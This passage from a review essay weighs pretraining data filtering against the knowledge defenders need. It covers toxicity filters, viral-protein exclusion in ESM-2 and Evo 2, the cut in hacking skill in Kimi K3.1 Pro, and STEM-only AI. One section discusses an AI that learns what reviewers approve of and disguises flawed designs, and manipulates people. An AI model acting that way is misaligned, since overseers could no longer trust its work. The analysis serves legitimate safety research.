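Steering worked best on the model trained with about 10% 4chan data, and at higher shares the toxicity that remained after steering began to rise again. Li and colleagues don't recommend a share of 25%, and they say that developers would have to find the right amount by experiment. They compared almost no toxic text with a large amount of some of the worst on the web, so their results are weak evidence about a mild filter that removes only extreme documents. Posts on 4chan also differ from C4 in slang and informality, and these differences may explain some of the improvement in detection.

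### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

A model might be able to learn about harm from explanations, without reading raw abuse. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. They trained one model on all the text and another only on documents that scored 0.

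For further models, they added new material to the safe text, one kind at a time. They began with rewritten versions of documents that scored 1 to 3. In one rewrite, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then turned those dialogues into articles on why the requests were wrong, and called these articles moral education.

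Every model then went through the same safety training, after which all of them refused nearly every harmful request. The models differed only after Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but can still weaken safety training. The model trained on all the text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten documents lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral education lowered it to 20.0%.

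Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They also warn that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but their own results show little sign of one, as supporters of filtering would expect. The average score on nine general tests was 42.8% after training on all the text and 42.7% after training on only the safest.

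The five-point rise in compliance is modest evidence, since it comes from one pair of models. The later improvements are larger but have less to do with exposure to harm. Refusals and moral lessons train the behaviour that the test measures, so they would probably help a model whatever else its training data contained. The rewritten documents are more relevant, and they lowered compliance by about ten points compared with safe text alone.

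None of these results measures whether a model can recognise harmful language, since a model may comply with a request that it could correctly label as harmful. Rewritten text might also be a poor substitute for raw text in training a moderation tool. Maini and colleagues wanted every rewritten sentence to be harmless when read alone, so a model could learn from these sentences why slurs hurt people without learning how people use slurs.

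Another of their methods may suit moderation better. During pretraining, they inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe passages so that the model would associate the marker with harmful text. When answering, the model then avoided continuations likely to lead to the marker. Together with the added material, this reduced compliance to 8.4%. Compliance was about 30% when they applied the markers only during later fine-tuning.

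### Whose language the filters remove

Toxicity filters also remove harmless text, and they remove more of it from some groups than from others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Dodge and colleagues (2021) that blocklists like the one used to build C4 suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators. This could hurt the detection of harmful language as well as the representation of these groups, because a model needs plenty of ordinary mentions of a minority to tell them from attacks.

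Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the imbalance for people named in web text. The C4 list would remove 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, compared with 3% for women and 1.6% for men from post-colonial countries or minorities. The Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.8, removed about 0.1% of the mentions of every group, so the imbalance depends heavily on the filter. Not all of the imbalance is error, since the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

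Stranisci and colleagues found a wider gap for transgender people. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the C4 list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages cover only text that some filter had flagged, so they don't show how much writing about transgender people a whole corpus would lose. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people, because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people. A developer who relied on that list would keep more ordinary writing about transgender people but could also miss abuse aimed at them.

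Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged, including a film review's mention of a drag queen. The real error rate could be quite different, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model labelled toxic or demeaning. Filtering can therefore remove harmless text about a group and still leave in abuse of that group.

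Counting sentences probably understates the loss from a blocklist that discards a whole document for one word. Neither audit involved training a model on the filtered text, however, so the effect on detection remains a plausible guess. Stranisci and colleagues cite research showing that existing classifiers misread slurs that queer speakers have reclaimed, and that they perform worst on writing by the communities they are supposed to protect. If developers use such classifiers to filter a corpus, a model trained on that corpus may make the same mistakes.

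### Whether attitudes differ from facts

O'Brien and colleagues accept that exposure to harmful text can sometimes make a model safer, but they doubt that this applies to hazardous science. Their biology filter gave lasting protection, whereas filters for toxic and generally harmful text had sometimes left models easier to attack. They suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities, meaning attitudes or styles of response that require no precise knowledge. A model that has never read 4chan can still piece together an insult from novels, arguments and news reports, but it is much less likely to piece together an obscure experimental result in virology.

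O'Brien and colleagues offer this as speculation, and they tested part of it on two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The two models performed about equally well on general tests. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to make them comply with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning but much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. They take this as evidence that filtering has a limited effect on attitudes, but warn that the result may not hold for large models.

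The support for the hypothesis is thin. O'Brien and colleagues proposed it partly to explain the results of Maini and colleagues and then tested it on models from the same study, so the retest is hardly independent. The evidence about facts comes from biology models four times as large, which the researchers tested mainly for knowledge rather than behaviour. Neither team compared both kinds of filter on the same model with the same tests, so differences in size, corpus or method of attack could explain part of the contrast.

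Even if the hypothesis is right, a filtered model may still be poor at detecting abuse, because detection depends partly on facts. For example, a number or phrase may have a hateful meaning only within an extremist group, and few documents may explain it. By the reasoning of O'Brien and colleagues, a model wouldn't learn such a specific fact if a filter removed those documents. This would fit the large losses that Longpre and colleagues found on DynaHate, although they didn't examine which examples the filtered models got wrong.

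Work from 2026 bears on the hypothesis only indirectly. Filtering can change a model's attitudes at first. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, removing toxic sentences significantly reduced the model's bias, and removing the same number of harmless ones did not reduce it as much. It is less certain that such changes last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how text about AI systems affects a model's own behaviour. Filtering out this text added only marginal gains once the corpus included artificial documents with positive examples, and those gains shrank after later training. This suggests that filtering has little lasting effect on attitudes, but the positive documents may have left little to improve.

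*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the choice of pretraining data as a strong influence on capabilities and propensities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that filtering works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Both expert reviews rely partly on the experiments by Maini and colleagues or O'Brien and colleagues, so neither adds a new test.

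*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering can give durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets propensities or niche scientific topics. The conclusion about niche topics doesn't fit a simple division between facts and attitudes, because a niche topic is as factual as a broad one. A model may be able to work out a niche topic from the science around it. If so, the breadth of the filter matters as much as the kind of text it removes, and developers would have to remove most of a field to keep out one dangerous part, losing much more useful knowledge.

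## The view that attack and defence draw on the same knowledge

Critics of filtering argue that removing most of a field from a model's training data would also hurt defenders, who have far more legitimate reasons to use the model than attackers do. A vaccine designer needs to know where antibodies can attach to a virus and how the virus might change to escape them. Someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous would ask many of the same questions. In software, an engineer who repairs a flaw has to understand how an attacker could exploit it, and may write a small working attack to check that the repair holds.

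This argument combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that removing one subject can damage others, so a model that has never read about virology might also be worse at genetics or immunology. The second is that the removed subject is valuable in itself. Virologists would find such a model less useful even if it knew genetics and immunology perfectly.

Most tests of collateral loss, including those of Chen and colleagues on chemistry and biology, measure only the damage to other subjects. If the removed knowledge is itself useful to defenders, a more effective filter deprives them of more of it, and better classifiers won't prevent that loss.

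### A filter for viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on whether filtering harms a model's abilities in other subjects. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and public databases record which organism each string comes from. A filter can use these records to identify viral proteins, whereas a filter for web pages has to guess what each page is about. If filtering out viral proteins made predictions for other proteins worse, misclassified data would be an unlikely explanation.

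The experiment used ESM-2, a popular design for protein language models. An ESM-2 model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest of the chain. Maiwald and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each.

The researchers trained some models on the full database and others on versions with one of four nested sets of proteins removed. The narrowest set contained only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the database. The second covered all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The third covered every virus, including those that infect bacteria. The widest, at 4.8% of the database, added proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the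 most data removed.

They first measured how well each model filled in hidden amino acids, using the same loss as for text, −ln *p*, measured in nats. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, filtering changed the average loss by at most 0.008 nats at any model size, so the typical probability that a model gave to the correct amino acid changed by less than 1%. On viral proteins, the widest filter raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.161 nats, so this probability fell by about 15%.

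The next test was closer to practical use. In a laboratory experiment called a deep mutational scan, biologists make many versions of a protein, each slightly altered, and measure how well each one works. A protein model can rank the same mutations without any laboratory work. Maiwald and colleagues compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

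Here *n* is the number of mutations and *d* is the difference between a mutation's two ranks. If a model ranks five mutations correctly but swaps the last two, the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives about 0.

The researchers used 217 sets of laboratory results, 31 on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from training lowered the average correlation on the viral sets by 0.124 and left it essentially unchanged on the rest. The drop was 0.068 at 650 million parameters and was not statistically significant at smaller sizes.

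The fall of 0.124 means that the filter removed almost half of the model's already rather weak ability. In a follow-up experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter averaged 0.141 on viral proteins, and the reported gap implies that the unfiltered model scored about 0.26. Other protein models predict viral mutations better than ESM-2, so filtering might lower their scores by more.

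The last test was about protein structure. When a protein folds, amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. For each protein, the researchers took the model's most confident guesses about which distant pairs touch, as many guesses as the protein has amino acids, and calculated the percentage that were right. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on non-viral ones. The small gain may be due to chance differences between training runs, but it is not a sign of damage.

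### Which viruses the model lost

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while that of the model trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071. The filtered model's gain was thus 36% of the unfiltered model's, though with so few sets of results the true figure could be between 13% and 60%. On non-viral proteins, its gain was 99% of the unfiltered model's. Larger models evidently did not make up for the missing proteins by generalising from the rest. Maiwald and colleagues also trained their models for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and the gap was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have widened it.

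The effect varied greatly between virus families. The table shows the change in correlation at 3 billion parameters after all viral proteins were removed.

| Proteins | Sets of results | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviruses, such as HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviruses, such as dengue | 3 | −0.294 |
| Influenza and related viruses | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviruses, which infect bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |
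| All viral proteins | 31 | −0.124 |
| Non-viral proteins | 186 | About 0 |

Only the drop for retroviruses is clearly more than chance. The six retrovirus sets account for just over half of the total drop on viral proteins. The flavivirus drop looks almost as large, but it is based on three sets, and its margin of error includes zero. Retroviruses also account for about 78% of the measured rise in loss on hidden amino acids.

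This seems to be because the unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins better than those of any other viral family, so they had more ability to lose. That is a problem for a developer who wants to limit the harm to medicine. In the test on hidden amino acids, most of the effect was on human viruses that Maiwald and colleagues did not class as pathogens of concern. In the mutation test, the filter greatly reduced an ability that could help people who study HIV, but barely changed predictions for influenza, a more obvious pandemic threat. At least for this model, the size of the loss depended more on how much the model would have learned about a virus without the filter than on how dangerous the virus is.

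In the two largest models, filtering also did more harm to predictions of viral fitness (how well a virus with a given mutation grows) than to predictions of protein stability. This makes sense, because the same physical rules keep proteins folded in viruses and in people. A filtered model can still learn those rules from human and bacterial proteins, but those proteins contain less information about what helps a virus spread.

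Little knowledge carried over even from one virus family to another. When the researchers removed only some families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. Removing only human viruses raised the loss nearly two thirds as much as the widest filter did, while removing about one forty-second as much data. These results favour narrow filters, because a developer could target a few families and leave the model useful to people who study the others. But the model had no good substitute for the missing data on a targeted family.

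### What it costs to recover the ability

Maiwald and colleagues also measured how much computing it takes to bring a filtered model back to the level of the unfiltered one. For the largest model, recovering the ability to fill in viral amino acids took 12 to 20 hours on a high-end H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. Recovering the ability to predict mutations took about a third as much computing. Based on the reported amounts of computing, the cost was lower for smaller models, at about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model and about $1 for the 150-million-parameter model.

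These estimates leave out the cost of finding and preparing suitable data, and the researchers didn't look for the cheapest method. At 650 million parameters, recovery also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which is more than the filter raised it.

The low cost weakens the argument that filtering harms defenders, at least for open-weight protein models. A vaccine laboratory that finds its model poor at viral proteins can fix the problem for less than the price of many laboratory supplies. But attackers with the data and the skill can do the same, so the filter is only a small obstacle to them too. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also have to control access to models or to the data.

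### Why defenders want viral prediction

In these experiments, removing a dangerous subject did almost no damage to the models' abilities in other subjects, which supports the advocates of filtering. The dual-use argument is much stronger when it concerns the value of the removed subject itself. For example, health agencies collect the genomes of circulating viruses and need to know which new variants are likely to spread or escape existing immunity. Testing every possible mutation in the laboratory would take too long.

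*Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes two projects that used ESM-2 for this purpose with the virus that causes Covid-19. Lamb and colleagues examine each position in the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, and predict which changes the protein is likely to tolerate. Ito and colleagues adapt ESM-2 using data on how fast past variants spread and how well they avoided antibodies, so that their model can estimate what a new spike protein means for immunity.

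Another study of the same virus, *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories*, concludes that protein language models are useful for understanding new viral pathogens. It notes that the training data for ESM-2 included the spike protein of the Covid-19 virus. The wider filters that Maiwald and colleagues tested would have removed that protein. They report no separate result for coronaviruses, so the harm to these projects is uncertain. It could be small, since the change for influenza was near zero.

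*Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* treats the same predictions as a hazard. The review describes how models trained only on viral sequences correctly identified known mutations that let influenza, HIV and the Covid-19 virus escape immunity. A list of such mutations gives surveillance teams an early warning, but it could also serve as a list of goals for someone with bad intentions.

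The knowledge needed for attack and defence doesn't overlap completely. A vaccine team also needs to know about manufacturing, dosing and clinical trials, which a filter for viral sequences wouldn't affect. An attacker would have to produce and spread a virus, which takes practical knowledge that a protein model lacks. Maiwald and colleagues warn that their scores measure ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that there is no accepted way to convert one into the other. Without a similar measure of benefit, nobody can say whether a drop of 0.124 prevents more harm than it causes.

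### Exclusions in released biology models

Some developers have already decided that the trade is worth making. In January 2025, the company EvolutionaryScale announced on its page *ESM3* that its later protein model, ESM3, had been published in *Science*. The company trained ESM3-open, the version that anyone can download, without viral proteins or sequences from a list of controlled pathogens and toxins. Maiwald and colleagues cite the developers' finding, similar to their own, that predictions of mutation effects became much worse for viral proteins and hardly changed for others.

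Evo 2 works with DNA instead of proteins. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from all forms of life. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, they reported that this made the model worse at interpreting human viral sequences and making predictions about them. ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance on certain tasks involving eukaryotic viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when the developers prompted the model for human virus sequences, it produced only random DNA.

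These tests show that Evo 2 performs poorly on the excluded viruses, but they can't show exactly how much of that is due to the exclusion. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well the model would have done without filtering, although later fine-tuning on excluded viruses improved some of its abilities.

The Evo 2 developers' choice of which viruses to exclude from the training data hinders some defensive work but not all of it. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, which doctors hope to use against antibiotic-resistant infections. ScienceBlog reports that sixteen AI-designed viruses of this kind attacked their target bacteria and left unrelated strains alone. But the developers excluded viruses that infect crops and livestock, as well as those that infect people. The model is therefore less useful to a plant scientist working on a viral disease of wheat, even though most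 crop and livestock viruses pose no direct danger to human health.

*Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a model made for virology, says that technical and biosafety problems have together held back the use of ESM and Evo models in the field. The technical problems are real, because viruses evolve quickly and differ enormously from one another, and a general model might struggle with them even without a filter. Still, the makers of a biology model can limit the collateral loss to almost nothing by the usual measures and leave virologists with a much poorer tool.

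### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Computer security knowledge is harder to remove cleanly, as the Chinese developer Moonshot AI found in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces an open-weight model made by training the earlier Kimi K3 much further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased, although the company had not set out to teach it hacking.

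Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general text used for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final training on tasks) and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts for comparison.

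The comparison used Moonshot's own test of real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, reports that the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint for each flaw. It then had to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to take control of the program, and retrieve a hidden string to prove that it worked. The model had up to three attempts and no strict time limit.

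*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. Guessing would score close to zero here, so the relative score is 81 ÷ 90.5, or about 0.90. The share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But even with the security material removed, the released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the version without the cuts had gained over K3, which is more than four fifths of the improvement.

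Moonshot started from K3 and made its cuts in later stages, so this isn't quite a test of pretraining filtering. Any security text K3 read in pretraining presumably still had an effect, and removing such text from the start might reduce the skill much more. The filter may also have missed some material. Even so, the result is very different from the one for viral proteins, where a filtered model gained little from getting larger.

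### Why programming skill carries hacking skill with it

Antipov reports Moonshot's explanation that general progress in programming, finding bugs and carrying out long series of steps also improves performance on security tasks. For example, a common kind of bug makes a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. To fix it, a programmer has to find out which input causes the problem, what the extra data overwrites and how the program behaves afterwards. An attacker needs to know the same things, and only the final step differs. A model that gets better at debugging through practice will therefore get better at most of the work of hacking, even if its training data never mentions hacking.

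O'Brien and colleagues start from the premise that precise facts come from a small set of documents, and the contrast between biology and code fits it. A model's knowledge of a retrovirus depends on having seen retroviral sequences, while its skill with code comes from millions of ordinary programs, bug reports and fixes, which no developer of a coding model could remove without weakening that skill.

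The dual-use argument has different implications if most hacking skill survives a filter because it is really programming skill. Most defensive skill would then probably survive for the same reason. Such a filter would hinder defenders less than critics fear, but it would also do less to restrain attackers than developers hope. A filter strict enough to restrain attackers would have to remove material on ordinary debugging, which would severely damage the model's abilities in other subjects.

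Nobody has published the measurements that would test this for Kimi. The accounts by Antipov, Maier and Constantin give no results on defensive tasks such as writing a patch, reviewing code for flaws or recognising malicious software. Moonshot says general programming ability stayed high and reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, which is close to the scores of the best commercial models. But this score is for the released model. The three accounts give no score for the version without the cuts, so a loss of two or three points would go undetected.

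The loss on defensive tasks could be smaller than the 9.5-point loss on exploits if models learn to patch mainly from ordinary code, which contains many examples of repairs. It could be larger for work that depends on knowing how attackers behave, such as reconstructing a break-in, because a security filter removes explanations of past attacks. Two versions of one model already exist, so Moonshot could measure the loss with a fairly modest set of tests.

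Outside testing has also left out defensive tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers writing exploits and attacking a simulated company network. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. K3 never gained full control of the target in the assessment's 41 exploit tasks, which all involved the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It succeeded a third of the time on Moonshot's test, which requires full control. So its successor's 81% is little guide to how that model would do against other software, let alone against a company that is watching for intruders.

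### Open release or vetted access

Moonshot gives a defensive reason for leaving most of its model's hacking ability in place. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the company's view that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected old systems. A hospital that still runs a program from the 1990s may have no budget for a security review and may not want to send its code to an outside company. It can download a model and use it to check the program for flaws on its own machines.

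The company's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, the size of the cut matters less than how the model compares with others afterwards. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above a rival open model to below it. The goal is coherent, but the filter then has little benefit, because attackers can download the rival model, as can defenders.

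The main alternative to filtering is to keep the ability in the model and restrict who may use it. Anthropic's GRAM makes this possible with removable modules, and Maiwald and colleagues also consider this an advantage of such methods over filtering.

Developers who run a model on their own servers can also restrict it without changing its training. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, refuses certain viral proteins. A developer could in principle lift such a block for a trusted laboratory. The two government institutes had similar access when they compared K3 with American commercial models, which they tested without the outer safeguards that the public versions have. The most capable of the commercial models gained full control in 20 of the 41 exploit tasks on average, so a developer can leave that much ability in a model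 that the public uses only with safeguards.

Vetted access answers the complaint that filters remove valuable knowledge more directly than a better filter could, because the people who need the knowledge can still get it. It has three weaknesses. It depends on safeguards that determined users may get around, whereas a filtered model contains less of the knowledge. It also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. A large vaccine company would pass easily, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software might not, and much of the world's software depends on such people. Finally, it is impossible with open weights. AsiaOne points out that once people have copies of the files, the developer can hardly restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards. Moonshot AI has since published the weights, and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers all 2.8 trillion parameters for download.

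In practice, then, an open-weight developer must choose between filtering and releasing the full ability to everyone. Governments may limit that choice. In October 2026, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, but only restrictions on AI tools that help find flaws. The milder treatment of flaw-finding tools suggests that the drafters recognised their defensive value.

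### Separate models for defenders

Supporters of filtering can reply that defenders don't need every general model to cover their subject. Most people who use a chatbot never ask about viral evolution or memory errors, and the few who do could use a specialised model. The general model would then be safer for the public, and experts would still have a model that could help them.

Such models exist in both fields. LucaVirus, the virology model mentioned above, learns from viral genes and proteins together. Protein Set Transformer is another model for viral genomes. In security, *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* lists MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as Microsoft's answer to other companies' large security models.

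*MiST* (2026) offers some evidence that extra security training can make a fairly small general model a better starting point for security work, without a developer having to build a new model from scratch. Its researchers gave this training to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, then trained both the original and the specialised version on three security tasks with checkable answers. The specialised version was more accurate at every point in this later training, and its behaviour had to change less to reach that accuracy.

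However, the result doesn't show that a specialist model can make up for a filter. As far as the experiment shows, Qwen3-8B's training data had not been similarly filtered for security text, so the extra training built on whatever security knowledge the model already had. The low cost of recovery in ESM-2 suggests that a filtered model can also become a specialist cheaply, but ESM-2 is far smaller than a commercial language model.

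Model size is a further difficulty in security. The Kimi results suggest that skill at finding flaws comes largely from general programming ability, and the models best at programming are very large and expensive. A small specialised model may be good at sorting reports of attacks but miss a subtle flaw that a leading general model would find. A defender with only the specialised model would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with the general one. Biology may be easier, because much of the useful knowledge there comes from specific data that a specialised model can learn from.

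A specialised model also brings back the original problem of who may use it. If anyone can download a strong virology model, filtering general models has achieved little. The developers of Protein Set Transformer considered this before releasing it and judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. For the same reason, the model is probably less useful for studying human disease. A model built for that purpose would need to be trained on viruses that infect humans, and its developers would have to either vet users or accept the risk.

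## The view that text about people should be removed despite the cost

Supporters of a fourth view would deliberately accept a much larger loss. They want to train a model on a corpus without text about human minds and social life. Ideally, the model would be very good at science and engineering but have almost no knowledge of the people who use it.

The idea began in proposals for how to design advanced AI. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) warned against designs that rely on "human models", meaning learned models of what people prefer, approve of or do, and called for more research on systems that work without such models. They also suggested that a system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe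 advanced AI*, described a specific version, STEM AI. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a similar AI that models minds only in ways its developers have approved. For a language model, removing text about people is the obvious first step towards any of these designs.

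### The expected benefits

Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI hasn't learned what they approve of. They imagine an advanced system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system knows about transport but not about its reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it has also learned what reviewers approve of, the design may merely please them. They compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

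A hypothetical case shows how much this could matter. Half of a system's designs are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. The chance that an approved design is sound is then:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the system learns to disguise flaws so well that reviewers approve 60% of the flawed designs, the chance falls to 0.6. Keeping the system ignorant of its reviewers doesn't entirely remove the problem, because developers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system will eventually favour a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the one inside a system that models its reviewers.

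Another expected benefit is protection from manipulation. To hide its activity or persuade someone, a system has to predict what people will overlook and how they will react. *HumanLLM* (2026), a project that trains models to imitate human biases and responses to social pressure, warns that such models are better equipped for social engineering and advises against using them in negotiation or political messaging. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that manipulation and deception require an understanding of other minds, but that this understanding also helps a model grasp what people want.

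Removal could also make some mistakes less terrible. If a bug caused a system to pursue a goal without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the goal concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences. In their toy example, a sign error turns a system built to satisfy people's values into one that works against them. A system with no representation of those values could still do enormous damage by accident, but it couldn't aim for what people fear most. Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative risks of modelling people: a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts agents might develop agent-like parts.

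Garrabrant later came to prefer a different argument, which he made in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He thought that after 20 years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but telling honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning seemed hopeless to him. Overseers could at least hope to enforce a ban on all reasoning about people. The probes that Li and colleagues used to find toxicity inside a model are a crude tool for telling what a system is thinking about, but they targeted one known concept rather than all thought about people.

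### What supporters concede

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it isn't obvious what such a system would be good for. Even a superb theorem prover, or a machine that could manufacture things atom by atom, wouldn't by itself lead to a better future. Tasks would also be harder to specify. Written objectives usually leave out something people care about, and a common remedy is to have the machine infer what people meant, which requires a model of people. Without one, someone has to turn every vague wish into a precise technical problem. Some human ways of thinking may be worth copying, but copying them could bring in information about human preferences.

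Hubinger expects that confining the system to science and engineering would severely limit its uses, but thinks that advances in fields such as protein folding could still be worth more than everything else advanced AI might offer. Hubinger is more worried that a STEM AI couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. It could speed up technology, including more powerful AI, without matching progress in safety.

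The protection might also be temporary. Hubinger notes that a model confined to technical problems could still create models without that limit. In Bensinger's transcript, Shah accepts that a STEM system somewhat smarter than people might be less risky than one trained with human guidance, but finds a vastly smarter one more frightening. If it had goals and wanted more resources, it would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly. Garrabrant agrees that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

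Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thinks the plan is likely to succeed. Garrabrant gives it a small but real chance and wants more people to study it because so few do. Shah would rather spend the effort on better human oversight.

### Harm that the model can't recognise

The difficulty of specifying tasks leads to a more basic objection, which is that a model that knows nothing about people can't notice when its answer would harm them, even though it also can't harm them knowingly.

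Suppose the owner of a small workshop asks a restricted model for the cheapest solvent that will strip paint from steel parts in an enclosed room. The model compares prices, how well each solvent dissolves paint and how quickly it dries. It might well choose dichloromethane, a powerful paint stripper that evaporates fast because it boils at about 40°C.

The model could even calculate the concentration of vapour in the air. One litre of dichloromethane produces about 380 litres of vapour at room temperature. If all of it evaporated in a closed room of 100 cubic metres, the air would contain about 3,800 parts per million. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health classes 2,300 parts per million as immediately dangerous to life or health. A restricted model trained without text about such limits would have no basis for flagging 3,800 as dangerous. It might list fast evaporation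 as an advantage, since the parts would dry sooner.

An ordinary model would probably warn the owner or suggest another solvent, even if the owner asked for neither. The owner could include a vapour limit in the question, but someone who knew the limit wouldn't need the warning.

A narrower filter might keep toxicology, because exposure limits are facts about bodies rather than minds. The training data would then include the danger of the vapour, but it might still leave out that people stand in the workshop for eight hours, close the windows in January and take off uncomfortable masks. Training on any of these facts would make the model's advice safer, but would also make the model a little better at predicting people.

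Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with catastrophes caused by much more powerful systems, so one poisoned worker doesn't refute their argument. But a more powerful system would also give advice on a larger scale. If thousands of factories adopted an industrial process it designed, the same gap in its knowledge could injure many people.

### Leaving the judgement to others

Supporters can reply that the restricted model doesn't need to judge harm because people can. A chemist would reject dichloromethane for the closed workshop at once. Relying on people's judgment works when the user is an expert and the danger is familiar. It fails when the user is the workshop owner, and it is less reliable for a newly designed compound whose effects on the body nobody has studied.

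Formal proofs don't remove the need for this knowledge either. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" whose designs come with safety proofs that ordinary software can check. But the system still needs a model of the world to prove that a device is safe, and enough common ground with the user to discuss what the device should do. In the workshop example, a correct proof that the solvent will remove the paint would not help the person breathing the vapour.

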